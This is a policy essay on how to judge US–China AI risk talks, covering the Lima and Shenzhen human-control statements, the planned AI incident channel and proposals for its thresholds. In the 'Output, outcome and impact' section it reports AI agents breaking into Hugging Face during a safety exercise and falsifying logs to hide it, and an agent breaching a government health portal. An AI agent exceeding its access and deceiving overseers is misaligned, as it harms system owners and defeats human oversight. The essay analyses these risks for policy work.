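# Criteria for judging whether US–China AI risk talks succeeded

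## The talks since 2023 and the vocabulary for judging them

The governments of the United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), have held talks since November 2023, with a long interruption, about the dangers AI poses to both countries. These include AI tools breaking into infrastructure, people using AI to help build biological weapons, software agents escaping their operators' control, and armed forces relying on AI. The talks have produced two pledges about human control of weapons, one of which only the US government has described that way, and a plan for an emergency line between the capitals. Observers disagree about whether this amounts to much, in good part because they use different criteria. Someone who wants the two governments to keep meeting may judge the same record differently from someone who wants fewer accidents.

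### Chronology

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met once under that agreement, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A newsletter article from May 2026, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, describes a two-year freeze after Geneva, with no formal discussion of AI risks.

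Donald Trump and Xi agreed to end the freeze at a summit in Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, confirmed the following week that the leaders would launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Beijing published no agenda, but Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, offered a narrow one, a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He thought talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to start.

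Around 20 September 2026, just before Xi's state visit to Washington, the two teams discussed AI during their eighth round of economic and trade consultations. Chinese state media publicised the exchange at once, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that a Commerce Ministry spokesman, He Yadong, then called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. It was the first only under that mechanism, since the Geneva talks came earlier. The gap in the talks lasted two years counting to the leaders' decision in Beijing, or two years and four months counting to the day officials met again. It also matters that AI was now discussed alongside tariffs and investment, and that He Yadong gave it one sentence in his summary of the round.

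Xi's visit ended on 25 September. Late that night the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", due to meet next by November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carried the matching Chinese announcement, with the next round set for November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and Washington said that both sides had agreed to use it. Beijing's foreign ministry went only as far as saying that it "respects the US side's wording", in a statement that Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quoted, and calls the same talks the China-US AI Dialogue. (Below, they are the 2026 dialogue.)

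Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The meeting, their third of the year, lasted about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day Bessent said on television that the two leaders had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

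### What remained open in early December 2026

Both governments had promised another session of the dialogue for November, and the Shenzhen summit does not seem to have been that session. Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("China–US AI dialogue: what should be discussed next", 2026) still described the next round as due that month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November, again within the trade consultations.

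No readout or news report of a meeting on that day has surfaced, so it is unconfirmed whether the session took place. The lack of coverage is weak evidence that it did not, because Chinese media had publicised the September exchange within a day or two. UDN also gives the agreed deadline as the fourth quarter of the year, whereas both governments had publicly said November. If UDN is right, a December meeting would be on time.

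Nothing public shows that the incident channel is operating, either. On 10 November, Bessent was still speaking of an agreement to establish one, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A few days before Shenzhen, an AFP explainer in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, described the channel as an idea that the leaders would try to bring closer to completion. There has been no later announcement that they did.

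Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Sky News Arabia's preview, *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026), covers a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, rare earth supplies, and a dispute over new Chinese business rules. It mentions no AI item, which does not rule one out, but neither government is known to have promised one.

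US and Chinese military officials have been meeting separately from the AI talks. They met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The Chinese summaries in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) contain nothing about AI. These meetings followed from the same improvement in relations between the two leaders, and could easily be mistaken for results of the AI talks.

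### Official talks, unofficial talks and readouts

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1. Participants speak for their states, and what they agree on carries at least political weight. Track 2 talks are unofficial and bring together scholars, retired officials and people from companies or institutes, without the power to commit anyone. Track 1.5 is a mixed form, which serving officials attend in a private capacity. Every meeting in the chronology above was Track 1.

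Unofficial contacts continue alongside the official talks. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on the November agenda from an account linked to Chinese state television, draws on conversations with a central participant in the Track 2 talks, a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator. The senator suggested that his state could build trust first while Washington moved slowly. Such conversations can range widely, and participants can float ideas that governments later adopt, or seem to. On 12 May 2026 Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued that a sweeping US–China framework was unrealistic and that the two sides should look for narrow steps. One of her examples, as summarised in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, was a communication mechanism for AI incidents. Four months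 later the governments announced one. The timing suggests that her proposal may have had some influence, but officials may well have reached the same idea by themselves.

Most of what outsiders know about Track 1 meetings comes from readouts, which are summaries that each government writes and publishes itself, choosing what to leave out. A readout differs from a joint statement, where both sides have to accept every word, and from minutes, which would record who said what. After the Washington summit, China's foreign ministry issued a single page that the Associated Press called "light on details" in a dispatch that ABC News published as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

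The Shenzhen talks show why it helps to read the two sides' accounts together. Bessent described an agreement about military decisions, but no written statement released after the talks contained it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua reported Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", wording that Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) set beside Bessent's. Xi's remark is broader and, on its face, a proposal by one leader. China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Perhaps both leaders agreed to exactly what Bessent described, but a point that both governments publish in similar words, like the plan for an incident channel, is better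 supported than one that a single official reports on television.

### Output, outcome and impact

Evaluators of public programmes commonly sort results into outputs, outcomes and impacts, and these categories also work well for diplomacy. An output is something the talks produce directly, such as a statement, another meeting or an agreement to set up a communication channel. An outcome is a change in what governments, laboratories or militaries do. An impact is a change in the harm the talks are meant to reduce, such as fewer or less severe crises.

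To see how the three connect, suppose that an AI agent built by an American company breaks out of a test and gets into the network of a Chinese power company. Something close to the breakout has already happened. In 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes both cases. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, worried that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it would be unclear how one government could assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

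The first link in the chain is an output, in this case a notification rule. Negotiators might agree that when an autonomous agent from one country gains unauthorised access to systems in the other, the first government must tell the second within a set number of hours. Anybody can check the rule the day it is published, and governments that keep the text secret can still confirm that it exists.

The outcome comes next, when an agency uses the rule. The American company discovers the break-out and reports it to an official in Washington, who decides that it meets the threshold and sends the notice. This depends on domestic arrangements that no bilateral text creates. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents, and probably technical staff assigned to the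 job. Evidence of an outcome is harder to find, because both governments have good reasons to keep the messages secret and outsiders would learn of one only if somebody chose to disclose it.

The impact comes last, when the notice prevents a misreading. Chinese officials have found an intruder in the power grid, traced it to an American address and begun to discuss a response. When the notice arrives, they believe it and treat the intrusion as an accident. All the value of the exercise lies in this impact, but confirming it would require knowing what the officials would have concluded without the notice, which they may not know themselves. Outside observers can't distinguish a crisis that the notice prevented from an intrusion that would never have caused one.

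Each link can hold while the next one fails. Governments can agree on a rule and never build the reporting system it needs. An agency can send a prompt and truthful notice that the other side dismisses, because a real attacker would also call the incident an accident. So the best-documented link is worth very little by itself, and the one people care about leaves almost no evidence.

The real talks have not completed the first link in this example. In September the governments agreed to have a channel, which is an output, but they have published no notification rule. A person connected with the Chinese negotiating team told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short and that the specifics would wait for November. The commentary lists what needed settling: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should follow if one side fails to report.

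### Five standards of success

People who judge the talks apply, often without saying so, one of five standards, and these fall at different points along the chain.

1. Agreed statements and continued meetings: the talks succeed if the two governments reach common positions and keep coming back, so that outputs are enough.
2. A working incident channel: what counts is whether an official on one side can reach the right person on the other during an incident and get a usable answer in time.
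3. Changed behaviour: on this standard the talks succeed when laboratories, regulators or militaries do something differently because of them, which is an outcome.
4. National interest: each government asks whether the talks left its own country better placed, and the two can reach opposite answers about the same meeting.
5. Crises that did not happen: success means that some harm which would otherwise have occurred did not occur, or was less severe, which is an impact.

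## Success as agreed statements and continued meetings

People who count statements and meetings as success value a statement for what officials can do with it. Hardly any of them think it makes people safer by itself. Suppose an American officer is worried about software that sorts radar warnings for Chinese nuclear commanders. Without an agreed text to cite, asking about the software sounds like spying. If both presidents have publicly endorsed human control over nuclear use, the officer can quote them and ask how China applies their words, and the Chinese counterpart can answer without first explaining to superiors why the subject came up.

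This cover probably matters more in Beijing. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language readout of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi told Trump that the key to keeping relations stable was to act on what the two heads of state had agreed, and that their teams' communication had to keep pace. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Wu Xinbo, a dean at Fudan University in Shanghai, urged working teams to talk more so that they could put the presidents' understandings into practice. In such a system, a mid-level official can safely raise a subject that the leaders have named, but perhaps not others.

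Later talks can also build on a short statement. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defended the Lima statement on these grounds, telling reporters that with nuclear risk "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

Three Fudan University research assistants made the case for continued meetings in the university's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), written after the Beijing summit of May 2026. They granted that the summit had produced less than people expected and that conditions for comprehensive cooperation were poor. They still thought it significant because the two sides had begun to develop a shared understanding of bottom lines and would keep talking. When conditions are poor, they argued, "the procedural value of communication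 itself becomes even more important". They also expected working-level contact to continue until the September summit. Neither government publicised an exchange until days before that summit, so either the contact was quiet or the forecast was too hopeful.

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank in Beijing, has stressed the need for common terms for the risks. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* observed that in many US–China exchanges, "AI" could mean anything from self-driving cars and face-swapping apps to a robot apocalypse. Two delegations can therefore spend a day on AI and discuss different things. One meeting is unlikely to fix this, since people find out whether they share a definition only when they try to use it.

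### The Lima statement

The Lima statement of November 2024 is the best-known output of the talks. Each government published its own readout, and the sentence they share doesn't mention AI, which appears only in the surrounding sentences. People often describe the statement as an agreement to keep AI away from nuclear launches, but neither government published quite that. The table compares the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) with the English version of the Chinese readout, in *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024) from China's Ministry of Commerce.

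| Subject | US readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | They "stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Risks of AI systems | The leaders affirmed the need to address them | No mention |
| AI safety | The leaders affirmed the need to improve it | No mention |
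| International cooperation on AI | The leaders affirmed the need to improve it | They affirmed the need to enhance it |
| Military uses of AI | The leaders stressed careful thought about risks, and development in a "prudent and responsible manner" | No mention |

The American and Chinese sentences on nuclear weapons match almost word for word, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Xinhua's Chinese report from Lima puts the nuclear clause in the same sentence as the dialogue on AI governance, so a Chinese reader would take it as a point about AI. Otherwise, the published statements share only general goodwill. A Reuters dispatch in Dawn quoted the American lines on nuclear weapons and on prudent military AI together and added that the Chinese summary "echoed this point", but the summary echoed only the nuclear line.

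Beijing may have left out the line on military AI because of the word "responsible." A year earlier, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) quoted Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, as saying that China often resists endorsing "responsible" military practices because it considers responsibility a politically charged concept without objective clarity.

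China was also slow to agree to the nuclear sentence. In *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, Nover (2024) described months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks and wrote that Beijing had held out against a public declaration until Lima. China had never made such a statement before, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). At Sullivan's briefing, a reporter recalled that China had recently refused to sign a document from Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan referred the reporter to Beijing and, when pressed, added only that the two sides had not had this agreement in California in 2023 and now had it. Whether the Geneva session helped is disputed.

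The United States had less to concede, because it had already promised, together with Britain and France, to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, as Breaking Defense reported. In October 2024, a month before Lima, a Biden administration memorandum also prohibited using AI to bypass existing launch procedures. The promise with Britain and France is broader than the Lima sentence. It covers the steps that inform a decision, which seem to include early warning and the analysis advisers give a president, whereas the leaders at Lima endorsed human control only over the decision itself. A president who ordered a launch because a faulty AI system reported incoming missiles would still be complying with the Lima wording.

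Sullivan conceded that the statement had not stopped anything that was about to happen, since he saw no imminent risk that either side would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He worried about the longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with strong AI capabilities would be unable to agree on "basically anything" in these fields. So he valued the Lima statement mainly as a sign that agreement was possible, and that sign is worth much less if no later agreements follow.

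### The Shenzhen commitment

The human control commitment of November 2026 would go much further, if it is what Bessent described. In his CNBC interview of 20 November, reported by The Straits Times, he counted it among the major achievements of Trump's trip. He said variously that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that nobody should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

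These are different commitments. The widest reading requires a person to take part whenever software picks a target or reroutes a supply convoy. The narrowest requires only that a person approve the start of a campaign, which machines could then run. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word in the Lima readouts, because an officer with ten seconds to accept a machine's recommendation is involved but may not be in control.

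VOA noted that the agreement does not appear in any written statement, so Trump's own account matters. He gave it to NBC on the day of the meeting, and it was vaguer than Bessent's. 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* ("APEC: Trump says he discussed AI with President Xi and both think some limits are good"), quoted him as saying that he and Xi both favoured some limits on SI, at least minimal ones. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions. The quoted remarks didn't mention the armed forces. Bessent sat beside Trump at the start of the meeting, so he may have passed on a detail that Trump left out.

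The Chinese readout doesn't settle the matter. In it, Xi called for human control of AI but did not mention military decisions. Xinhua also reports each leader's statements separately from what the two sides agreed, and its paragraph on agreement contains only a plan of action for the relationship as a whole. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported, based on the same readout, that both sides had pledged greater cooperation on AI, but each leader had called for it separately.

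At the White House on 24 September, Xi had already called for humans to keep control of AI technology, according to Xinhua's readout. The public record is consistent with two explanations. Bessent may have given a military meaning to a general remark that Xi was repeating, or Xi may have accepted a military limit in private and preferred not to publish it.

### "Super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence"

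By the time of the Shenzhen meeting, the two governments had already failed to agree on what to call AI. After the September talks, Trump wrote in a post quoted by Mint that Xi "seemed to like" the name super intelligence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump told reporters he prefers this name because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. China's foreign ministry replied politely without agreeing to the name, saying that it "attaches importance" to the US position and that, since the technology keeps developing, all parties could discuss the question in depth and seek consensus.

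Xinhua has since found a compromise on terminology. In its September readout, Trump uses 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. In the Shenzhen readout, he uses 超级智能 (super intelligence), while Xi still uses the ordinary term.

The dispute over the term "superintelligence" is partly about vanity, but it could affect what a commitment covers. The term often refers to systems that would far outdo people in every field, and Meta's chief AI officer used it that way in an essay that VOA quoted alongside Bessent's announcement. The Trump administration uses "SI" for AI in general. Negotiators writing a joint text in two languages would have to choose between these meanings. Under the broader one, Bessent's limit would cover the targeting and pattern-recognition software that both armed forces already had when Brookings surveyed the subject, while under the narrower one it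 may cover nothing now in service.

On AI risk and safety, the two governments' wording has moved closer. After the 2023 California summit, the White House wrote of addressing the risks of advanced AI and improving its safety, while Xinhua mentioned only a dialogue between governments, a difference Brookings noted. The Chinese readout of the Lima meeting again left out AI risk and safety. But in September 2026 China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and in Shenzhen Xi spoke of guarding against safety risks.

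People who believe in continued meetings would predict this sort of drift in wording, but it is weak evidence for their view because the official AI talks were frozen for most of the period in which the wording changed. Chinese officials had also attended the 2023 AI summit in Britain, whose declaration dealt with risks, so they could have adopted the word without American negotiators.

### Five tests of a text

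The arguments for counting outputs also imply five criteria for judging an agreed text. Both governments should have published it, so that officials on each side can cite it to the other, and its wording should be specific enough for a citation to help settle disagreements. To reassure people, it should go beyond existing policy, and breaking it should have serious consequences. Each government should still affirm it after a change of leadership, so that later officials can build on it.

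The Lima statement counts as joint only for its sentence on nuclear weapons, which both governments published. Beijing never published the promise about prudent military AI, so an American who reminded Chinese officials of it could not cite a Chinese text. Shenzhen fails this test because the Chinese government published nothing like Bessent's words, and a Chinese diplomat confronted with them could truthfully say so.

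Neither commitment is very specific. The Lima commitment has a clear object, the use of nuclear weapons, but neither readout explains what human control requires. The Shenzhen commitment lacks even a clear object because nobody has defined "major", and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the commitment would work. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He wanted experts to work out concrete scenarios in which AI errors start or escalate a war. Negotiators could also use those scenarios to define "major" by deciding whether it covers a blockade, a cyberattack on a power grid, or return fire from a drone swarm.

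Whether the commitments are new depends on the country. The Lima commitment added nothing to American policy and was narrower than what Washington had promised its allies. It was new for China as a public statement, though outsiders don't know whether it changed any procedure. The Shenzhen commitment would be newer for both countries because it covers conventional weapons. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council staffer, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the two countries' interests could align on nuclear weapons but that with conventional ones "it gets a little murkier".

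Beijing, however, has tended to call a weapon autonomous only if it operates without any human oversight and nobody can shut it off. If Chinese officials interpret Bessent's formula similarly, almost any system would count as having a human involved, and they could accept the formula without giving up any programme.

On the cost of breaking a promise, a little notation helps. Let *g* be what a government would gain by breaking its word, *p* the chance that the other side finds out, and *c* the price it would then pay. Self-interest alone will keep the promise if

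*g* < *p* × *c*.

At Lima, the two leaders agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The chance of detecting a violation, *p*, is small, because launch procedures are secret and neither government's readout provides for monitoring. But the gain from a violation, *g*, is probably zero or negative, since neither leader wants to lose control of a nuclear arsenal to a machine. The promise therefore holds, but it would have held without the agreement.

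For Shenzhen, the gain from cheating (*g*) could be large. According to Liao, China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and waiting for a human takes time. The chance of being caught (*p*) is low because an outsider watching a strike can't see whether a person approved it. The penalty if caught (*c*) is also low because there is no published text to cite against a violator. A binding agreement could raise *c*, but when the talks began, Breaking Defense found no sign that either country would accept binding limits on its use of AI. It also noted that US law arguably stops a president from agreeing to such limits without Congress.

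Since Lima, only the American half of the statement has been tested by a change of government. Asked in 2024 whether he had any assurance that Trump would implement it, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not." Xinhua's readouts of the September and November 2026 meetings do not repeat the nuclear sentence, but the omission does not amount to dropping it. A nuclear launch is surely a major military action, so Bessent's formula would cover it, though in looser language. Trump has two years left in office, and the Shenzhen agreement will be hard to pass on to a successor because it is oral.

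On these tests Lima is the better output. Shenzhen would matter more if Beijing published Bessent's version of it.

### Cheap talk and ritual

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. A year before the Lima agreement, Wang more or less predicted that it would be cheap talk. He expected any deal with China to be "low-hanging fruit", and thought "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" about AI-controlled nuclear weapons.

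Cheap talk can still be useful when both sides want the same thing. Two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge gain from an honest signal about who will go first, and neither needs a contract. Keeping machines from starting a nuclear war is a somewhat similar problem, which makes the Lima promise believable. But the shared interest also limits what the promise can achieve, because both governments would mostly have behaved the same way without it. Its main remaining benefit is that each side can worry a little less about what the other is automating. Each side might gain by cheating on limits on conventional military AI, so a promise there would need to change behavior more and would be harder to believe.

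But the agreement was harder to get than Wang's phrase suggests. In February 2023 the State Department included the existing American, British and French commitment in a declaration on military AI that it wanted other states to endorse. Many states welcomed the passage during consultations, but it became clear that the subject needed much more discussion. Bonnie Jenkins, the ambassador presenting the declaration, said the department had removed the passage so that it would not become a "stumbling block". Other governments hesitated over such a sentence and China held out for months, so agreeing to it was evidently a concession.

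However, China's concession may have been purely diplomatic. Zhao described China's strategy as countering American efforts to set standards for military AI. That would explain why Beijing stayed out of a US-led declaration but later accepted similar wording at a meeting its own president attended. Its resistance would then be evidence of its attitude to American leadership, but only weak evidence about its missiles.

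Continued meetings may also be a poor measure of success. Before the Geneva session, Brookings warned that governments without common objectives would create "another forum for ritual airing of grievances". The Chinese could use the meetings to protest against American export controls on chips, and the Americans could use them to condemn Chinese surveillance.

Chip disputes are probably more likely to take time from AI risks in the 2026 dialogue than in the Geneva talks, because officials have held the dialogue inside trade consultations. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Even the Fudan analysts, who value dialogue for its own sake, called chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity. Without minutes, outsiders can't tell whether a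 session was spent on AI risks or on chips, and it counts as a meeting either way. Counts can also mislead because talks can stall after they have been counted. At Lima, Xi credited the Biden years with more than 20 new or restored communication mechanisms, and within months the AI talks were at a standstill.

Defenders of small agreements answer that such agreements set precedents. Brookings recommended "early wins" to show both governments that the dialogue was worth the effort. One of its examples was an understanding that only humans can make nuclear launch decisions and that nobody should ever automate them. The agreement reached in Lima covered roughly the first part, human control of launch decisions, but not the commitment never to automate them.

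If the Lima sentence set a precedent, later texts should quote or extend it, for instance to early warning. Officials would cite it to start work on nuclear risk reduction, which Sullivan described as the family of practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. Other nuclear powers might adopt the wording, and each round of talks would settle something the previous one had left open.

So far there is little evidence of this. Sullivan declined to predict further steps. Bessent's commitment looks like a natural extension of the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to major military operations in general, but he did not mention Lima in the remarks that The Straits Times reported, and the administration could have arrived at the idea independently. Xi's words on human control barely changed between September and November. A Chinese readout that contains Bessent's limit on military operations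 would be better evidence, as would a text approved by Trump's officials that contains the Lima sentence. The plan of action that both sides promised in Shenzhen would be an obvious place for either.

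## Success as an incident channel that works when it is needed

By the second standard, the talks succeed if, when an AI system in one country harms the other or seems to, officials who can do something about it reach each other in time and believe what they hear. Agreed wording matters only so far as it helps them make contact. Apparent harm counts because governments that distrust each other may have little time or information to tell a fault from an attack, as Xiao Qian warned in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

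This standard requires fairly little of the two governments. They don't have to agree on how to regulate AI, and they can go on competing. Officials can also test a channel before anything goes wrong, which they can't do with a joint statement. The most detailed proposals for a channel come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written after the Beijing summit of May 2026, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of IAPS called such a channel "among the lowest-cost instruments available to either government".

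An incident channel does not make incidents rarer, so the two governments could fully meet this standard while AI accidents became more frequent. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) argued for a hotline as a second layer of defence, for the cases that prevention misses.

### What the governments announced in September 2026

Bessent raised the idea with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) quoted him proposing a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), he presented it as a means of communication, well short of a treaty, and the American side kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Beijing did not respond publicly that weekend.

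*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the announcements from the end of Xi's visit, which refer instead to "a bilateral communication channel". They omit Bessent's word "notification" and his reference to national security. The change may mean nothing, but a notification mechanism suggests that each side is expected to tell the other about certain events, whereas a communication channel only makes it possible.

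Neither announcement defines an incident. In written comments to the news agency AFP, published by The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel. The announcements don't answer either question. They also don't set a time limit for a reply or specify which facts to share.

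In mid-November the mechanism was still not operational. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The officials who met in New York were Bessent, the US trade representative Jamieson Greer, He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Any of them could get a message to his president quickly, but none is an AI specialist. It would also be a poor arrangement if the Treasury Secretary were the only person in Washington who could ask Beijing about a runaway agent, because he might be travelling when the incident happened.

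The agenda was also growing before the basic line existed. Bessent said in November that the two sides would discuss how to test advanced models as well as how to warn each other, and Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that the Americans wanted laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. A line can work without these additions, which may be good ideas but give negotiators more to disagree about.

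### When to pick up the phone

Specialists have suggested quite different thresholds. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, expected the governments to focus on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm. His example was a hospital that has to close because AI has accidentally caused a cyberattack on it. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property so severely that it requires an urgent, large-scale response. Their definition excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

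The table applies these thresholds, and Bessent's, to an agent that has got into a hospital's computers.

| Possible trigger | Agent present, no damage yet | Hospital closed for a day |
|---|---|---|
| The incident could affect national security (Bessent) | Unclear | Arguable |
| An agent gains unauthorised access (Triolo) | Yes | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | No | Yes |
| Danger that needs an urgent, large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh) | Probably not | Only if one hospital counts as large-scale |

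A low threshold for using the channel means that calls come early, while harm can still be prevented, but it could also overwhelm the people who answer. AI agents enter systems they have no permission to access, and most of these incidents will be trivial. A high threshold reduces the number of calls, but the first one comes only after harm has occurred, such as hospitals turning patients away.

One solution is to have two kinds of message, alerts and full escalations. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* describes a framework that grades harm on a five-level scale, then checks whether containing the spread needs help from another country, even if the harm falls below the threshold. Near misses that reveal a risk to other developers or countries justify an alert but not a full escalation. Under these rules, an AI agent found idling in a hospital network would prompt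 a short technical notice rather than an urgent call to a minister.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that some incidents would be accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and others deliberate attacks using AI. She thought communication should quickly reach the two leaders if nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure were affected. Her distinction is sensible for planning, but during an incident officials may be calling because they don't know which kind they have. Elmgren and Koh would use other mechanisms for clearly adversarial incidents that investigators have attributed to a state. The limit to clear cases matters, because if officials kept every suspected attack out of the channel, they would exclude the cases in which a misunderstanding could do most harm.

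### The IAPS proposals

Elmgren and Koh suggest giving the line to civilian agencies. In the US, the State Department could lead, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with the companies that build frontier models. The State Department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges notices about nuclear arms, so it has some of the systems needed. For China, they suggest that the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the lead AI regulator, lead together, or that the regulator lead alone.

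Pairing a diplomatic office with a technical one is meant to address what Xiao calls the "expertise-authority gap". People who understand frontier AI mostly work in companies, universities and specialist groups, while government has the power to manage a national crisis. Xiao would start smaller, with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, and let them grow into something more formal.

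Civilian hosts may be safer than the armed forces, because Beijing has tended to cut military contacts when it is angry. But the Geneva AI talks were a civilian exchange, and they still had no successor for more than two years.

Under this proposal, notification would be voluntary and neither side would accept enforceable commitments. Elmgren and Koh worry that China might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier mechanisms, but they argue that it has less reason to if it is as worried as Washington. They see signs of this concern in China's 2025 national emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. A voluntary rule is weakest when a government is most tempted to stay silent. If a Chinese AI agent had shut down an American hospital and nobody in Washington had traced it, Beijing could keep quiet without breaking any promise.

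The post also proposes three tiers to govern when officials use the channel and how it operates in each case. It doesn't define the tiers, but they may well follow the distinctions it borrows from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, between information sharing, incident reporting, and incident response. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines information sharing as a continuous exchange of safety-relevant knowledge in several directions, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. Incident response would presumably mean contact while the two sides deal with the event.

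Routine use of the channel is probably the most valuable part of the plan. Elmgren and Koh want officials to exchange technical information regularly when there is no emergency, so that the people at each end know one another and the procedures. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* similarly recommends that technical experts in the key agencies be in frequent contact and exchange information without either side having to make concessions.

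*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren (IAPS, September 2026), proposes a larger design. It would make the notification procedure part of a standing dialogue modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. Officials would also develop shared definitions, share information routinely and review past incidents together. Unlike the earlier post, this plan includes military officials, in their own subgroups, and would adapt existing defence channels for accidents involving military AI.

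The review after an incident usually gets too little attention. A month later, teams from the two governments can compare what each believed at the time, when the message arrived, and whether it changed anyone's mind. Without a review, neither government learns whether its notices do any good.

Any of these designs could fail because of staffing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-through.

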